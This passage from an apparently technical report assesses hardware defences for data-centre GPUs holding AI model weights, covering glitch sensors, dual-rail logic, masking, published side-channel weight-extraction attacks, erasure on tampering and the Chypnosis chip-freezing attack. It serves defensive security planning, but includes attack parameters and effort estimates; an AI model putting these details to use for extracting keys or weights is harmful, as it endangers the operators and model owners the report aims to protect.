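*Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025) describes a simple droop detector. It sends the same clock signal through two chains of buffers, one of which is two buffers shorter. The signal normally arrives first through the shorter chain, but a droop on that chain's supply slows it enough to arrive second. On a test chip described in *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026), the detector settled on the correct output within two clock cycles, despite a suspected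 timing flaw. At 2 GHz, that is 1 nanosecond, which is fast enough to respond during a 10-nanosecond droop.

Adaptive clocking also makes mild glitches harmless, whether the workload or an attacker causes them. But it encourages vendors to run their chips with smaller voltage margins, which leaves less room for an alarm threshold. It also changes the clock that a glitch detector monitors. The Rice monitor should tolerate this if the clock and the gates slow down together, but a sudden change in frequency would probably set off an alarm. The monitor needs 7 to 26 clock cycles to lock on to a new frequency, and it doesn't detect attacks during that time.

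The right threshold also varies across the die. *Core tunneling* reports that manufacturing variation makes some compute blocks much more vulnerable to voltage noise than others on the same GPU. It proposes stopping the vulnerable blocks' clocks during a droop, which allows smaller margins and reduces energy use by 15% on average. Security sensors would need similar local settings. Intel calibrates one sensor per chip at the factory, and calibrating thousands would add testing time to every GPU. The Rice monitor finds the normal clock width by itself, but the designer still has to choose its acceptance window.

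Voting between sensors can prevent some false alarms. Suppose a GPU has 6,400 sensors and each one malfunctions independently once in 1,000 years. The GPU would have about six false alarms a year if any single sensor could set off a response. Requiring two neighbouring sensors to trigger within a microsecond of each other would eliminate nearly all of them.

Voting is much less effective against droops, because they affect several sensors at once. A glitch on the main supply resembles a chip-wide droop, and an electromagnetic pulse resembles a local one. A rule that ignores an alarm raised by only one sensor could also miss a pulse confined to a small area.

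A GPU could instead compare each voltage droop with its own activity. Leng and colleagues trained a model to predict local droops from activity in the register files and the units that dispatch work. They used it to reduce droops, but a security controller could use it to flag droops that have no matching burst of work. An attacker could time the glitch to coincide with a real burst, so this check would make attacks harder without ruling them out.

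### Ageing and temperature

A detector threshold that is correct at the factory may be wrong a few months later. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged an FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage. A ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, and the reading from a time-to-digital converter fell by 44%, from 58 delay steps to about 32. More than three-quarters of each change occurred in the first 100 hours, so a GPU maker could age its chips briefly before setting the detectors' thresholds.

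The chip's built-in temperature sensor stopped giving valid readings between 14 and 36 hours into the test and raised no alarm. The team couldn't identify the cause. They recommend independent checks for invalid readings, since a failed sensor may otherwise be mistaken for one that has detected no problem.

In a separate experiment, they placed 79 time-to-digital converters across another FPGA and varied its temperature from 0 to 80 °C. Some sensors sped up as the chip warmed and others slowed down, so no single temperature correction would have worked for all of them. GPU sensors would have a similar problem, since compute blocks heat up and cool down with the workload.

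Sensors that recalibrate themselves can follow these changes, but Cetin and colleagues warn that an attacker might shift the conditions gradually until the sensor treats dangerous ones as normal. They recommend limiting how far a sensor can adjust and letting it adjust only under trusted conditions. They add that even a nearby sensor may not be exposed to the same disturbance as the circuit it protects, and that extra sensors don't help if they all depend on the same power, clock or alarm wiring.

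### How many sensors a GPU would need

Electromagnetic pulses act locally, so protecting the compute logic requires sensors all over the die. The estimates below assume one monitor every 0.5 mm in each direction, or one per 0.25 square mm. The density actually required depends on the attacker's probe and on how a disturbance spreads through the GPU's power wiring. The power column uses the Rice monitor's measured maximum of 1.12 milliwatts.

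| Coverage | Monitors | Area at the measured 65 nm size | Area at the simulated 28 nm size of 459 µm² | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dies, one per 0.25 mm² | 6,400 | 9.6 mm² (0.6%) | 2.9 mm² (0.2%) | 7 W |
| Both dies, one per 0.0625 mm² | 25,600 | 38 mm² (2.4%) | 12 mm² (0.7%) | 29 W |
| 4 mm² security block, one per 0.25 mm² | 16 | 0.024 mm² | 0.007 mm² | 0.018 W |

At the assumed spacing, full coverage would use 0.5% of Blackwell Ultra's maximum power. The fabricated 65 nm monitor is too slow for a 2 GHz clock, so a GPU would need a version in a newer process, which should also be smaller. Even with four times as many monitors, the area would be acceptable to a vendor that wanted the protection. Calibration and false alarms are more serious obstacles than area.

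Whether the compute blocks need glitch sensors depends on what the operator wants to protect. Someone trying to steal keys would mainly target the firmware check or an encryption engine, because an error in a matrix unit normally produces only a wrong answer. One exception is reverse-engineering neural networks, which Liu and colleagues list among the published uses of flipped bits.

The stronger reason to place sensors near the compute logic and memory interface is to keep the model behaving correctly. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that electromagnetic pulses could corrupt model data on NVIDIA edge modules, but did not test data-centre GPUs. It argues that safety training offers no robust guarantee unless the hardware is fault-tolerant.

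An operator concerned only with keys could start with the 16 monitors over the security block, where a quiet supply allows a tighter threshold. The H100's copy engines also hold session keys, so they would need their own monitors, with thresholds loose enough to tolerate nearby voltage droops.

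## Dual-rail logic and leakage from the compute units

Glitch detectors don't catch an attacker who only records the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions, because recording doesn't disturb the chip. Designers therefore have to make those recordings less informative. Dual-rail logic does this by having each gate draw nearly the same current regardless of the data it handles. The overhead is acceptable for an encryption engine, but it would eliminate most of the throughput of a GPU's matrix units.

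### Why ordinary logic reveals its data

Hwang, Tiri and colleagues (2006), in *AES-Based Security Coprocessor IC in 0.18-μm CMOS*, explain that an ordinary gate draws significant current only when its output rises from 0 to 1. The supply then charges the capacitance C of the gate and its output wire to the supply voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². An output that stays at 0 or 1 draws almost no current, and one that falls from 1 to 0 discharges to ground. The chip's power draw in each clock cycle therefore depends on how many outputs rise, which depends on the data.

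Attackers compare recordings of the power draw, called traces, with the draw they predict for each guess at the secret. They usually base the prediction on how many ones a value contains, or on how many bits flip when one value overwrites another. To find a weight instead of a key byte, they multiply each guess by a known input and predict the draw from the product. If the signal halves relative to the noise, they need about four times as many traces.

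### One AND gate in dual-rail logic

Tiri and Verbauwhede, in *A Logic Level Design Methodology for a Secure DPA Resistant ASIC*, showed how to build dual-rail logic from standard gates. Their method, wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), carries each bit on a true wire and a complementary wire that holds the opposite value. WDDL replaces an AND gate with two gates, one that computes AND from the true inputs and one that computes OR from the complementary inputs, which gives the opposite result.

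Each clock cycle has two halves. In the first, called precharge, special registers set all four input wires to 0. Both gates then output 0, and the zeros travel on through the rest of the circuit like a wave. In the second half, evaluation, the inputs take their real values:

| Inputs a, b | Complementary inputs | AND output | OR output | Wires that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
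| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exactly one output wire rises in every case. Levi, Bellizia and colleagues point out in *Ask Less, Get More* that without the precharge, two complementary wires would still reveal whether the output had changed since the last cycle.

### Where the balance fails

The pair draws constant power only if its two output wires have the same capacitance. Otherwise the energy differs by (C<sub>true</sub> − C<sub>false</sub>)V² depending on which wire rises. Hwang's team laid out each pair as one wide wire, then split it into two parallel wires of equal length on the same layer. Their design software calculated identical capacitances but left out second-order effects. The AND and OR gates also arrange their transistors differently, and manufacturing variation makes even neighbouring transistors behave differently.

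Timing causes another imbalance, known as early evaluation. An OR gate's output rises as soon as one of its inputs is 1, whereas an AND gate has to wait for both. Suppose input a arrives before input b. If a is 0, its complement is 1 and the OR output rises at once. If a is 1, neither output can rise until b arrives. The pair draws the same charge in both cases, but when it does so reveals a. Designers can make the gates wait for all their inputs, but this adds logic and delay.

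WDDL also addresses only the current that gates draw when they switch. Idle transistors leak a little current, and the amount can depend on the data. Hwang and colleagues found this leakage too small to exploit on their chip, but warned that it might become large enough at 90 nm and below or at higher temperatures. A data-centre GPU has much smaller transistors and runs hot, so their result may not apply to it.

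### Measurements on a dual-rail encryption chip

In the best-known silicon test, reported in *Prototype IC with WDDL and Differential Routing*, Tiri, Hwang and colleagues built two versions of the same AES encryption engine on one 180 nm chip. One used ordinary gates, and the other used WDDL with matched wiring. They then attacked both through their supply current.

| | Ordinary engine | Dual-rail engine | Ratio |
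|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.79 mm² | 2.45 mm² | 3.1 |
| Power at 50 MHz | 54 mW | 200 mW (the team's estimate) | 3.7 |
| Highest clock frequency | 330 MHz | 85.5 MHz | 0.26 |
| Highest throughput | 3.84 Gb/s | 0.99 Gb/s | 0.26 |
| Traces for the easiest key byte | 320 | 21,185 | 66 |
| Mean traces per key byte found | 2,133 | 255,391 | 120 |
| Key bytes not found | None | 5 of 16 after 1.5 million traces | n/a |

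Needing 120 times as many traces means that the signal was about 11 times weaker relative to the noise. The original WDDL paper reported power fluctuations 50 times smaller. If the attack signal had shrunk by the same factor, the attack would have needed 2,500 times as many traces. Unequal wiring probably explains part of the gap. For some of the recovered key bytes, the chip drew less power as more bits changed, which implies that the complementary wires had the larger capacitance. The five unrecovered bytes had almost perfectly matched wires.

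Tiri and colleagues overstated the difficulty for an SL5 adversary when they called the attack "de facto infeasible". Their equipment recorded up to 400 traces per second, so 1.5 million traces take about an hour. The five missing bytes leave 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible keys, which Hwang and colleagues acknowledge an attacker could search by brute force. An attacker who didn't know which five bytes were wrong would have up to 4,368 times as many keys to try, which a large computer cluster could still do. However, the team had the advantage of a signal marking the start of each encryption. They considered the attack almost impossible without it, because the dual-rail engine draws the same current whether or not it is encrypting.

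That constant current uses a lot of power in circuits that are often idle, because dual-rail gates keep charging and discharging unless the designer stops their clock. When the whole coprocessor ran its normal protocol at 50 MHz, the ordinary version drew 36 mW and the dual-rail version drew 486 mW, more than 13 times as much.

### Masking and added noise

Masking randomizes the data inside the chip but leaves the power draw uneven. To mask a bit v, the chip generates a random bit r and stores two shares, r and v ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Each share on its own is random, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both. With enough noise, the number of power traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the size of the circuit grows much more slowly. Ordinary gates can undermine masking by briefly switching to wrong values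 before they settle, which may mix the shares.

Masking the weights would be harder than masking a key. A GPU could split each weight w into random shares w₁ and w₂ that add up to w, multiply both by the input x, and add the results. But it would need new shares each time it used a weight, because an attacker could recover fixed shares separately. Blackwell Ultra would need at least 8 TB of random numbers per second to keep up with its memory.

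Each share also has to be as wide as the final sum for the arithmetic to work. For 8-bit weights and a 32-bit sum, each multiplier would be about four times as large, and two would be needed in place of one. By this estimate, even the simplest masking would cut throughput in the same area to about an eighth, before counting the random number generators, and the inputs would still be unmasked. Floating-point weights are harder to mask this way because rounding stops the shares from cancelling exactly.

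A designer can also add noise to the supply current or place a regulator between the supply and the logic. Levi and colleagues consider noise a weak defence on its own because its protection grows only in proportion to its overhead. Matching WDDL's 120-fold gain would require raising the total noise to about 11 times its original amplitude. A regulator that serves the whole chip can hide the chip's activity from someone measuring the supply cable, but a small electromagnetic probe may still pick up the current on the logic side of the regulator.

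Levi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the defences. They tested a 65 nm chip with several AES engines that used WDDL, local noise generators or both. Since masking amplifies existing noise, they argue that designers should weaken the signal and add noise before adding more shares. This suits an encryption engine, where several layers of protection are practical.

### The throughput of protected matrix units

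No one has published a dual-rail matrix unit for a GPU, so the estimates below apply the ratios from the AES chip to a GPU's matrix units, holding either their total area or total power constant. The clock ratio is the least certain. Precharge takes up half of each cycle, so a protected unit would probably run at no more than half speed, but a careful design might avoid the rest of the AES engine's slowdown.

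| Clock of the protected units | Throughput at the same area | Throughput at the same power | Area needed at the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% of the original, as measured | 8% | 27% | 3.2 times the original |
| 50% | 16% | 27% | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 32% | 27% | 0.8 times |

The GPU dies cannot grow, so area is a tighter constraint than power at any realistic clock speed. At the measured ratios, an operator would need about 12 protected GPUs to match the matrix throughput of one ordinary GPU. Each protected set of matrix units would use only 31% of the power of the original set, but the die would have no room for more units to use the rest.

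Text generation might slow down less than these figures suggest, since memory bandwidth often limits it. When the matrix units spend most of their time waiting for weights, they have throughput to spare. Training and processing long prompts use the matrix units more heavily, so most of the loss would occur there.

Dual-rail matrix units would draw nearly constant current, which would also remove many of the load steps that make glitch detectors hard to calibrate. But they would not protect the registers, caches and buses that the weights also pass through. Designers would have to convert those too, slowing down or enlarging more of the GPU.

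### A protected AES core

The same ratios matter little for a single encryption engine. Even at its original 180 nm size, the dual-rail engine would take up 0.15% of the area of the two GPU dies. It could encrypt a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a microsecond, so nobody would notice the slowdown when the GPU starts up or establishes new keys.

Bulk encryption needs more hardware. At 0.99 Gb/s, one engine would take 39 minutes to decrypt enough data to fill Blackwell Ultra's 288 GB of memory. Intel has built engines in the 100 Gb/s class, which dual-rail logic would slow to a quarter of their speed. About 20 of these slowed engines could keep up with the link to the CPU if it carried 64 GB per second. A designer would have to decide whether the copy engines need this protection too, or only the security block.

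Copy engines that encrypt data probably need more protection than dual-rail logic alone, because they use their keys so often. Tiri and colleagues argued that most systems would replace a key before an attacker could collect 1.5 million traces. A copy engine that moved 64 GB per second under one key would encrypt 1.5 million 16-byte blocks in about 0.4 milliseconds. The attacker may not capture every block, but changing the key every few hours would not prevent the attack. Adding masking to the dual-rail logic would offer more protection.

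### What researchers have recovered from small devices

Published attacks have recovered neural network weights from edge GPUs, the small modules that manufacturers put in cameras, drones and robots. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first such attack and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *Kraken* extended the attack to tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix units. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) attacked a language model running on a small computer's ordinary processor.

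| Source | Target | What the team recovered | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | NVIDIA Jetson Nano | 9,564 16-bit parameters from two layers of an image model | Up to 20 million traces, 10 days of recording |
| Horvath and colleagues | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | 316 8-bit weights from one layer | Up to 3 million traces, 1 day of recording |
| *Kraken* | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | All 288 weights in the first layer of a small image model | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average |
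| *Kraken* | NVIDIA RTX 4090 desktop card, from 1 metre away through glass | One of three target weights in a language model, with the other two narrowed down | 2 million traces |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, no GPU | Generated words and the rough meaning of prompts, but no weights | 120,750 traces to train and test the attack |

The results on edge GPUs are solid evidence that weights leak during ordinary inference, but they cover only a small part of each model. After collecting and aligning the traces, Horvath and colleagues needed five to six minutes of computation per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine about 11 years, or 1,000 machines about four days. The team said recovering their whole image model was beyond their own resources but not a state's. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey from July 2026, gives a slightly lower trace count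 for the 10-day attack, about 15 million.

*Kraken* shows how quickly the attacks can improve. It modelled the combined power draw of 32 threads that run the same instruction together, whereas Horvath and colleagues had modelled a single thread. Combining several moments that involved the same weight reduced the number of traces needed, in its best example, to just over 10,000. The attack targeted the tensor cores' writes of results to registers, not the arithmetic inside the cores, so dual-rail logic confined to the matrix units would not have stopped it.

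The test on the RTX 4090 is much weaker evidence. The team assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each target, which left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth for the three target weights. *Kraken* describes the long-distance attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

Alhalawani and colleagues' study is about user privacy rather than weight theft. Their system identified generated words with 97.2% accuracy when choosing among only 50 words it had been trained on. For words outside its training set, the correct word was among its top 100 candidates, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, in 67% of cases. The method requires the model's weights, which are public for the Llama model they used. An attacker without a secret model's weights could not apply it directly.

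### How far the results extend to data-centre GPUs

No published experiment has recovered weights from a data-centre GPU through its power draw or emissions. Horvath and colleagues did not test such an attack, but they expect it would work but require more resources, because a large model can keep every compute block busy and the attacker might need several probes.

More compute blocks add noise, but perhaps less than expected. Blackwell Ultra has 160 of them, 20 times as many as the Orin Nano. If a probe picked up all the blocks equally and their noise was independent, an attack that needed 300,000 traces on the Orin Nano would need about 6 million on Blackwell Ultra, fewer than Horvath and colleagues collected in 10 days. A probe close to one block would pick up less noise from the others. Parallel work can even help the attacker, because a GPU applies the same weight to many inputs at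 once. When Horvath and colleagues processed 16 inputs together instead of one, the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

The number of weights is a greater obstacle. At five minutes each, 300 billion weights would take 100,000 machines nearly 30 years. Better software would shorten this, as would 4-bit weights, which have only 16 possible values to test. The attacks on 8-bit weights also relied on setting some inputs to zero, which is difficult with a language model because it converts each word into a fixed list of numbers that a user can't choose freely. *Kraken* estimates that an attacker might have to test up to 2<sup>44</sup> combinations to find one 16-bit weight, even if they could hold the other inputs constant.

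Fine-tuned models take less work to extract. Many companies start from a public model and train a small set of additional weights with a method called LoRA. An attacker who has the public model needs only those additional weights. This shortcut matters less at SL5, because a company close to automating AI research would be more likely to train its own model from scratch.

Metal shielding works against an attacker at a distance, and *Kraken* considers it sufficient without masking. The 100-decibel rack shielding in the SL5 draft would cover the 2.6 GHz signal that leaked from the RTX 4090. With that shielding and the same noise at the antenna, the attacker would need ten billion times as many traces.

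Someone who can open the rack is inside this shield. The cold plate still puts metal over the dies, but there are no public measurements of how much it weakens their emissions. It may also leave some sources uncovered, since Horvath and colleagues found usable signals at the power-supply components beside the chip as well. They removed the heatsinks from their modules and cooled the modules with a fan, which would not be enough for a data-centre GPU. An attacker who could solve the cooling problem and reach the package might get the weights faster by tapping the memory wires.

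## Erasing keys and weights when tampering is detected

Meshes, light sensors and glitch detectors only detect tampering. To protect the secret, the chip must then erase it before the attacker can read it or block the erasure. This erasure, called zeroization, is much easier for a key than for a model's weights, and false alarms can make it expensive.

### From sensor to reset

Smartcard makers rarely publish their alarm logic. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, does. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* and OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* describe this sequence:

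1. A sensor or self-checking circuit sends an alert to a central alert handler over two wires that carry opposite values. If an attacker forces both wires to the same value, that also raises an alert.
2. The handler assigns the alert to one of four classes, adds it to that class's count and interrupts the processor.
3. If the count exceeds a threshold, or the software doesn't deal with the interrupt in time, the hardware takes over.
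4. The hardware sends the processor an urgent interrupt, wipes secrets, disables the processor and encryption engines, and resets the chip.

The suggested settings allow 10 clock cycles for wiping secrets and 10 for disabling the chip. At 24 MHz, the two steps together take less than a microsecond.

The handler also tests its wires at random times, about once every 31,000 cycles, alternating between incoming alert lines and outgoing response lines. It therefore tests each of the chip's 64 alert lines about six times a second. With 6,400 lines, one for each glitch sensor on a GPU, each line would wait an average of 17 seconds between tests. The design accepts at most 248 alerts, so a GPU would need several handlers or about 26 sensors per line. The response lines carry a regular heartbeat signal. If it fails, the circuit at the far end responds on its own, according to OpenTitan's *Alert Handler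 Technical Specification*.

### Keys a chip can and can't erase

A chip can quickly erase a key in registers or battery-backed memory, but the erasure can leak information. If the chip overwrites the key with zeros, only the bits that were 1 change, so the power draw reveals how many there were. Designers can avoid this by overwriting the key with random bits. A value that stays in the same place for a long time can also leave a faint imprint in the transistors, which an attacker may be able to read after the erasure. Regularly inverting the stored bits reduces the imprint.

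A chip can destroy a key stored in fuses by blowing the remaining fuses, which turns the key into a row of ones, but this needs a programming voltage, takes longer and can't be undone. The H100's device identity key is in fuses, so wiping the GPU's session keys leaves it in place. The GPU could block access to the fuses until the next restart, but that would not stop someone from reading them under a microscope.

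A chip can also derive its key from physical variation between chips, using a physically unclonable function (PUF). For example, small manufacturing differences make some memory cells start up as 0 and others as 1. The chip turns this pattern into a key when it needs one, usually with stored correction data to remove errors. No key is present while the power is off. The chip can erase the correction data or any keys it has encrypted under the PUF key, but it can't erase the variation itself. While the PUF key is in use, it sits in ordinary registers and needs the same protection there as any other key.

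### Clearing plaintext weights

Erasing a key protects only the data encrypted under it, such as recorded traffic between the CPU and GPU. Weights that the GPU has already decrypted remain readable until it overwrites them. Overwriting all of Blackwell Ultra's HBM at 8 TB per second takes at least 36 milliseconds. A GPU with 192 GB would take 24 milliseconds at the same bandwidth, and 288 GB at Rubin's 22 TB per second would take 13 milliseconds. The table compares these times with those for the rest of the GPU. All times are estimates.

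| Secret | Time to clear | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key in registers | 0.5 nanoseconds | One cycle at 2 GHz |
| Registers in the compute blocks | 0.3 microseconds | 256 KB per block, 512 bytes per cycle, all blocks at once |
| Shared cache | 13 microseconds | 128 MB at 10 TB per second |
| HBM | 36 milliseconds | 288 GB at 8 TB per second |

Clearing the HBM takes about 70 million times as long as clearing the key. If an attacker needs hours to expose a die and a sensor detects the work early, there is time to clear either one. The difference matters if the attacker cuts the power as soon as the alarm goes off, which could interrupt the wipe. A half-finished wipe leaves half of the weights intact, whereas an attacker with half of a 256-bit key would still face 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities for the rest.

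Cutting the power also starts to erase the HBM, because DRAM cells lose their charge unless the chip refreshes them. The data can take seconds to fade, or longer if the attacker cools the memory. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker chills ordinary memory modules and reads them before the data fades. HBM is harder to attack this way, because the attacker can't unplug it and would have to regain control of it inside the same package.

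Encrypting the HBM would make erasure much faster. OpenTitan does something similar with its on-chip memory, which it scrambles under a temporary key. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* specifies that an alarm resets this key to a fixed value and blocks access to the memory, a state OpenTitan describes as terminal. The data is still there, but the chip no longer has the key to unscramble it. According to the documentation of Open Se Cura, a related open-source project, the reset happens one clock cycle after the alarm.

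On a GPU, encrypted HBM would also defeat an attacker who taps the memory wires. But encrypting 8 TB/s (64,000 Gb/s) of memory traffic would take 640 engines of the 100 Gb/s class that Intel has built. The GPU would still have to overwrite its caches and registers separately, because they would hold plaintext. OpenTitan can overwrite its memory with pseudo-random data, but its *Theory of Operation* for the memory controller says that the pseudo-random sequence offers no strong security guarantees.

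### Freezing a chip before it can erase anything

The *Chypnosis* attack lowers a chip's supply voltage fast enough to freeze the chip before it erases its secrets. At the reduced voltage, the logic gates are too weak to drive each other and the clock stops, but registers and memory cells keep their data unless the voltage falls further. Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (2025) explains that the name combines "chip" and "hypnosis".

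The team attacked three FPGAs: AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7, and Microchip's PolarFire SoC. All three use 28 nm processes. The Kintex-7 normally runs at 1 V and froze at 0.555 V. The PolarFire could hibernate anywhere from about 0.9 V down to 0.2 V. Whether the built-in voltage sensors raised an alarm depended on how quickly the voltage fell:

| Chip | Slow drop | Fast drop |
|---|---|---|
| Kintex-7 | 400 milliseconds: alarm | 80 microseconds: no alarm |
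| PolarFire SoC | 61.6 milliseconds: alarm | 430 nanoseconds: no alarm |

The PolarFire did not erase itself after a fast drop, even when the team had configured it to. The attack succeeded less often at higher clock frequencies, probably because the sensor then takes readings more often.

The team also tested two stopped-clock sensors that two of its members had helped design. Both detected the stopped clock, but neither could overwrite the secret, because overwriting needs a working clock edge. OpenTitan's alert handler failed too, even in a configuration that can respond in four clock cycles, or 167 nanoseconds. The team ran that test on a Kintex-7 with AMD's voltage sensor, so it doesn't show how a manufactured OpenTitan chip with its own sensors would perform.

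Once a chip is frozen, the attacker has as much time as they need. *Chypnosis* reports that laser logic-state imaging could distinguish a stored 0 from a stored 1. An earlier version of the paper gives a scan time of about 35 minutes per register bit, so scanning a 256-bit key one bit at a time would take about six days. The team also read data by sending radio-frequency signals into the supply wiring and measuring their reflections. After 20,000 training measurements, they recovered the first byte of an AES key that masking had split into three shares.

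No one has shown the attack on a GPU. The voltage sensors the team defeated are fixed circuits like those in ordinary chips, but the team acknowledges that FPGAs may be more vulnerable because of their larger internal capacitance. The team also removed nearly all the capacitors from the PolarFire's supply, because stored charge slows the voltage drop. A GPU's supply stores far more charge, some of it inside the package, where an attacker can't easily remove it.

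However, a busy GPU drains its capacitors quickly. If an attacker disconnected the voltage regulators and left 1 millifarad of capacitance, a current of 1,250 A would lower the voltage by 0.3 V in about a quarter of a microsecond. That is faster than the drop on the PolarFire, although the GPU's current would shrink as the voltage fell. Keys and weights in registers and caches might then stay readable. The frozen GPU could no longer send refresh commands to the HBM, which would gradually lose its data unless it was already refreshing itself.

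### Defences against freezing, and the vendors' replies

The team's main defence is to erase registers through their asynchronous reset lines, which work without a clock and still worked on the frozen FPGAs. Resetting every register to 0 would leak the number of ones to someone measuring the power draw, so the design stores each secret bit and its opposite in a pair of registers, in random order. An alarm forces one register to 0 and the other to 1, which hides the original value from that measurement.

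This defence stopped the attack on both AMD and Microchip FPGAs. On a small AES engine, the defence and its clock sensor raised power from 116 to 143 milliwatts, lowered the maximum clock frequency from 197 to 151 MHz and almost tripled the amount of logic. These overheads would be acceptable in a security block but not in a GPU's compute logic.

The earlier version of *Chypnosis* also suggests burying the supply wiring inside the circuit board, sealing the board in a tamper-sensing enclosure, or using sensors that erase data without a clock. Designs for such sensors existed at the time, but no one had manufactured one.

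The security block could also have its own capacitor and a switch that isolates it from the main supply during a sudden voltage drop. If the block draws 0.06 W at 0.8 V, a 1-microfarad capacitor could power it for about 1.3 microseconds before its voltage fell by 0.1 V. At 24 MHz, that is about 30 clock cycles, enough for OpenTitan's fastest response. The switch would have to react much faster than the sensors that failed in the experiments.

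Both vendors published advisories in September 2025. In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD says it believes its Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips are affected, and lists 12 other product groups under investigation. AMD recommends a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset, though it had not tested this defence itself. It also warns that the attack can work on any chip without an effective response to low voltage.

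Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) recommends the same defence for customers' designs on the PolarFire SoC. Microchip considers the keys that protect the FPGA's configuration file very unlikely to leak, because the chip derives them in several steps from a PUF and uses them only during programming, which usually happens in a trusted location. That argument doesn't apply to a GPU's identity key, which is used at every start-up, including in an attacker's laboratory.

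### Chips without power

The sensors on a GPU in a shipping crate need a power source to work. A small 3 watt-hour lithium cell could supply about 70 microwatts for five years. That is enough for a small key memory and a very simple sensor, but the Rice University glitch monitor needs at least 200 microwatts. The battery has to power the sensors that protect the key as well as the key memory. Thermal laser stimulation extracted the battery-backed key from an FPGA whose battery did not power such sensors.

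Capacitors can supply the energy for erasure if someone cuts the power. Overwriting 288 GB of memory would take about 9 joules at an assumed 4 picojoules per bit, which a capacitor of about 0.2 farads could supply by discharging from 12 to 6 V. The memory controllers would need additional energy. Clearing a key takes so little energy that a microfarad is enough. But capacitors slowly lose their charge, so they can't protect a chip stored without power for months.

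The simplest protection is to ship the GPU without weights or session keys, which the operator can load after inspecting the hardware. A fused identity key is still at risk, and so is a PUF-derived key if the attacker can switch the chip on and make it derive the key. The GPU can also arrive with a probe hidden in its package, and it holds no erasable secret whose loss would reveal the tampering.

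### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator has 100,000 GPUs with 6,400 sensors each, and any one of these 640 million sensors can trigger an erasure. False erasures would stay within one a month only if each sensor averaged no more than one false alarm every 53 million years. If each sensor malfunctioned once every 1,000 years, the operator would face about 53,000 false erasures a month.

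Voting between sensors would deal with most of these malfunctions, but not with voltage droops. For droops, the whole GPU must meet the target of one false alarm in 100,000 months, or about 8,300 years. If a GPU's load changed sharply 1,000 times a second, its detectors could misread only one in 260 trillion of those changes and still meet the target. A margin of six standard deviations allows about one error in a billion if the noise follows a normal distribution, so each GPU would raise a false alarm about every 12 days.

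Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a GPU raises at most one false alarm per 100,000 months, a vendor would need about 300,000 GPU-months of operation without a false alarm, equivalent to running 10,000 GPUs for two and a half years.

### Pausing, resetting, erasing or destroying

Milder responses make false alarms cheaper but leave more for an attacker. The losses and recovery times below are estimates.

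| Response | Loss after a false alarm | Recovery | What an attacker may still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Seconds of work | Automatic | All secrets on the chip |
| Reset | The current job and session keys | Minutes, from the last saved state | Stored keys, and weights if the HBM is not wiped |
| Erase | Stored keys and all plaintext | Hours or days, after inspection and loading of new keys | Keys in fuses |
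| Destroy | The GPU, about €30,000 | Replacement | Little, if destruction is complete |

OpenTitan's suggested settings trigger no automatic response to an alert from the sensor controller, but they shut the chip down after a serious fault in the AES engine or key manager. The chip's owner can make the sensor response stricter, and the settings can vary with the stage of the chip's life. A GPU operator could similarly choose erasure during shipping and a milder response in a guarded building, where someone can check the rack within minutes.

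But a pause would help an attacker who is about to freeze the chip. *Chypnosis* notes that handling an alarm in software adds hundreds of microseconds, far too slow against a fast voltage drop. A GPU could instead wipe its session keys and the plaintext on its dies at the first alarm, since it can replace both by restarting the job. It could wait until a second sensor also detects tampering before erasing anything that requires a technician to restore. Someone who only wants to disrupt the operator could still trigger alarms on purpose, and severe responses make this sabotage more effective.

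Physical destruction can remove secrets that erasure can't, including fused keys and PUFs. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) proposes using small explosive charges and argues that they offer stronger guarantees than zeroization. Of eight tests, four destroyed or shattered the chip, one only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had little or no clear effect. The talk calls the method reliable when the charge is correctly placed, but eight tests are too few to show that its failure rate is low enough for an SL5 defence. They also don't show whether an attacker could still read fuses from the larger fragments.

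Explosives in a data centre also require permits, trained staff and containment that protects people even when someone tampers with the device. The talk leaves certified containment to future work. Blowing fuses to disable the GPU, as the FlexHEG proposal suggests, is much safer but leaves the silicon available for study. Both methods depend on a sensor and a trigger that work while the chip is under attack. If the trigger needs a clock, freezing the chip could also stop the trigger.

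After an erasure, the operator's staff should inspect the GPU and decide whether to trust it again before loading new keys. If the GPU could get new keys automatically, an attacker could set off the alarm, install a probe and wait for the operator to reload the weights. The vendor should also revoke any certificate for the old keys. A fused identity key makes recovery easier because the GPU can still prove which chip it is, but that also makes the key worth stealing. A vendor could use the fused key only to request new keys and require a separate, erasable key before any customer sends weights. An attacker who extracted the fused key would then also have to get past the inspection.

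## Hardening only the block that holds the keys

The security block is the cheapest place to add smartcard defences because it takes up little of the die. But researchers have broken several comparable blocks in other chips, sometimes with less than $50 of equipment.

### What current security blocks contain

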